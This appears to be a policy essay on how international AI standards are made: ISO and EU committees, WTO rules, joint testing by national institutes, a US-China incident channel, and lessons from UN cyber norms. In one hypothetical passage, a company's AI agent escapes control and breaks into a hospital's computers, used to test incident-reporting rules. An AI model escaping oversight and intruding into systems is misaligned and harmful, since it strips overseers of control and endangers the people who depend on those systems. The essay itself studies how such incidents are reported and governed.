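The international committee on AI standards could hardly work without Americans, because they run it. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, set it up in 2017 with an American chair, Wael Diab, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. ISO's page for the committee shows that Diab's term runs to the end of 2027 and that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat from Washington. ANSI is a private organisation, so it doesn't need the White House's permission to take part.

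National standards bodies send experts to write a draft, then comment and vote on it. Each participating country has one vote. A standard normally passes if two-thirds of those countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The United States therefore cannot block a standard alone, though a committee's chair and secretariat strongly influence which drafts move quickly.

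Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint AI committee in which the United States has no vote, though American companies can send experts through their European offices. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work, and asked the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission told the Ombudsman it held no documents showing who the experts work for. Seven Commission officials observe the committee and advise on the law, but they cannot vote or draft. The Commission checks each finished standard before giving it legal effect.

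That final check can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but it is less likely to catch an undemanding one, because the Commission says it cannot interfere in the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. The complaint is therefore serious, and the public would want to know if most of a drafting group worked for companies that would have to follow the standard.

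The work is also late. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023, and the two bodies missed a deadline in autumn 2025, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, blames the tight timetable, the size of the committee and the need for different groups to agree. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so the experts could not simply adopt an ISO text.

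In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure, to skip the formal vote on any draft that got a positive result when circulated for comment, and to deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). The faster procedure also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the procedure could undermine consensus. Companies follow voluntary standards partly because their own experts helped to agree on them, so a rushed text may have less support.

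The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard published in July 2026. It covers how a company that makes high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, should organise, document and check its work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard gained legal effect on 14 October.

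By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standards were supposed to support. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the late standards as one reason why companies faced a heavier burden than expected. Duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

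None of this delayed the rules for frontier models, because developers could rely on the Code of Practice instead of a harmonised standard. Independent experts wrote the code in about ten months. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC does not cover general-purpose models, so the European standards due next will do little to address frontier safety. So far, a small group of experts working under a legal deadline has served Europe much better than a large committee seeking consensus.

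### How trade law helps an international standard

ISO standards are voluntary, but trade law gives governments a reason to use them. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that regulates a product must base its rule on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's purpose. If a safety rule follows the standard, the WTO presumes that the rule doesn't restrict trade unnecessarily.

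Suppose ISO published a test for whether someone could trick the AI in a warehouse robot into hitting people, and Brazil required every imported robot to pass it. An American manufacturer would have to comply to sell there, and the United States would struggle to win a complaint against Brazil. If Brazil invented its own test instead, it might have to explain why the ISO one was not good enough. The EU lost a case like this to Peru in 2002, over a rule that only one European species of fish could be sold as "sardines", even though an international food standard allowed sellers of other species to use the name with a description.

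The agreement could therefore help a country impose an international standard on American companies without Washington's consent, but it has three large gaps for frontier AI. First, it covers goods, while most people use frontier models as an online service, and the WTO's rules on services give international standards much less weight. Second, it does not require any country to regulate, so the United States could leave an ISO test out of its own law. Third, the United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore leave it unresolved by appealing.

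There is also no international standard yet that limits how dangerous a frontier model's abilities can be, so the trade rule will matter only if a test for this is agreed on first.

### Joint testing by national institutes

Government testing institutes are probably best placed to develop an international standard, because they can work faster than ISO and employ people who test frontier models every week. Britain's AI Security Institute, the strongest outside the United States, has tested American models before release, some of them jointly with its American counterpart.

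The institutes have also worked together without the United States. In July 2025, members of their international network tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore and Britain led the work, and Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea took part. In an earlier exercise, the network had found that small differences in method could change a model's score.

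The effect can be very large. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt would expect a success rate of 10%. An institute that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, would expect

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Two institutes that test the same model under different conditions could reach opposite conclusions about it, even if both used a danger threshold of 50%. If they agreed on the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit, they would settle most of what a technical standard has to specify. Companies might then adopt the method voluntarily, since they could run one test instead of several.

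Testing is difficult without American cooperation because evaluators depend on developers for access to closed models such as Claude, whereas anyone can test a model released for download. No British law requires an American company to provide a model before release, so the company can end the testing whenever it likes. The US government can also end it. Under the terms of the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models, British evaluators would have lost access along with all other foreign nationals. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to examine models on the EU market, but an American company facing a European order to give access and an American order to refuse it would very probably obey the American one.

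Joint testing can produce a good measuring method without the United States, and the institutes have started work on one, but there is no guarantee that anyone will be able to use it on the most capable models.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Talks with China need the US government's consent, but not a vote in Congress or a global institution, and they could bring in the only other country with comparable developers. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. The last official talks had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, those talks, in Geneva, went badly partly because the Americans sent mostly technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy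 officials.

At their summit in Washington in September, the two leaders added a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI", for Trump's "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". Neither government said what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would run it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

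Trump set a clear limit on cooperation with China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology while it was ahead. The two countries could still warn each other about accidents, since short warnings would give away little technology, but his position rules out, for now, the shared testing that a common safety standard would need.

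Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects the planned US-China channel to deal with cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, which covers part of the first requirement. The United States has no federal equivalent for AI.

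Suppose one of Cedar's agents escapes on 1 March and gets into a hospital's computers in Shanghai, but nobody is hurt. Under California's SB 53, Cedar might not have to report the escape, because the loss of control caused no death or injury. If it did have to, it would have until 16 March to tell the state's emergency office, which would then have to tell Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Without either report, Beijing might be the first to tell the American official at the end of the line about the escape.

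Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, and new American limits on technology exports overshadowed the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted both countries to keep AI under human control.

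If Bessent is right, the promise goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an oral promise that only one government has described is hard to rely on, and it doesn't affect how companies test their models. The Asia Society, a New York institution that studies US-China relations, argues in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

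In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. If the United States stays out of international standards work, some of those countries may adopt Chinese methods and definitions instead of European ones.

### What happened to the UN's rules for cyberspace

The United States, China and Russia have already taken part in United Nations efforts to agree on rules for a fast-moving technology. Government experts began work on state behaviour in cyberspace in 2004, but the first group failed to agree on a report. In 2015, a later group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks.

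On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. A Russian expert had helped write the norms, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The UN could not punish anyone. The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017.

The norms have had some use. Governments cite them when they accuse another state of an attack, and all UN members reaffirmed them in 2021. In 2024, after 20 years of work, the UN also opened a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a cyber emergency, which is close to what the United States and China now want for AI.

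| Agreement | Work began | Agreed | Time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber norms | 2004 | 2015 | 11 years | Voluntary |
| First harmonised standard for the AI Act | 2023 | July 2026 | About 3 years | Voluntary, but gives legal protection |
| EU Code of Practice | Autumn 2024 | July 2025 | About 10 months | Voluntary, but backed by a law with fines |
| US-China incident channel | May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months | A promise, with no definition of an incident |

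The difference in speed has a lot to do with how many parties had to agree, and on how much. The US-China channel was quick because the leaders left out the hard parts. The EU's code is the only one of the four that was both fast and detailed. It had two advantages that the UN lacks: legislators had already decided the duties, and the experts did not need every government's approval for each sentence.

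A smaller agreement can sometimes spread. In September 2015, after American officials had threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal the other country's business secrets by hacking. The G20's leaders endorsed the same principle two months later. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, though the decline began before the deal, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. It seems two powerful countries can advance a rule further in a few months than the UN did in a decade, but the rule lasts only while both want it. This offers some hope for Britain's plan to use the G20, but also gives reason to doubt that the plan could succeed while the United States objects.

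### Would an American law help or get in the way?

A national law can lead the companies that must obey it to support an international one. In 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. The companies complained that foreign rivals could still pay bribes, and American governments spent years pressing other countries to adopt the same rule. In 1997 the members of the OECD, an economic organisation of rich countries, signed a treaty requiring the same ban. A federal AI law might have the same effect on Anthropic and OpenAI, which would gain if Chinese and European competitors had the same compliance costs. But the bribery treaty took 20 years, even though the United States already had a strong law.

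A national law can also get in the way of international standards. The United States has its own car safety standards and never joined the 1958 UN agreement under which many other countries recognise each other's approvals. American manufacturers certify their own cars, while European governments require approval before sale. Neither system is clearly weaker, but each has its own tests, officials and companies used to it, so manufacturers still build different versions for the two markets. An American AI law could create a similar divide if it set up a licensing system that could not recognise foreign evaluations.

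The history of the compute threshold is more encouraging, because it suggests that a weak national rule persists mostly in the country that set it. American states copied the figure in Biden's order and have kept it, but the EU later chose a stricter level for the same kind of measure.

Congress's definition of an incident could still affect other countries through negotiations. If the definition covered only events close to a catastrophe, American officials would have little legal basis for collecting reports of anything smaller, and so could not share such reports with the Chinese or British governments. The FRONTIER Act's definition would be broad enough, since it includes loss of control and the theft of model weights even when nobody has died. A reporting duty is the part of a federal law that would help an international standard soonest, because governments could pool the reports while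 they were still arguing about tests and thresholds.

Preemption matters more for the tests. Under a federal floor, Massachusetts or California could require developers to pass a test agreed on by Britain's institute and its partners, even if the federal government rejected it. A federal ceiling would prevent states from doing this wherever it covered outside evaluation. The Under Secretary could still adopt the same test by regulation under the FRONTIER Act's clause on international approaches, but an administration that rejects "globalist" rules would be unlikely to do so. Under a ceiling and without such a regulation, only Europe would be able to make most American developers use the test.
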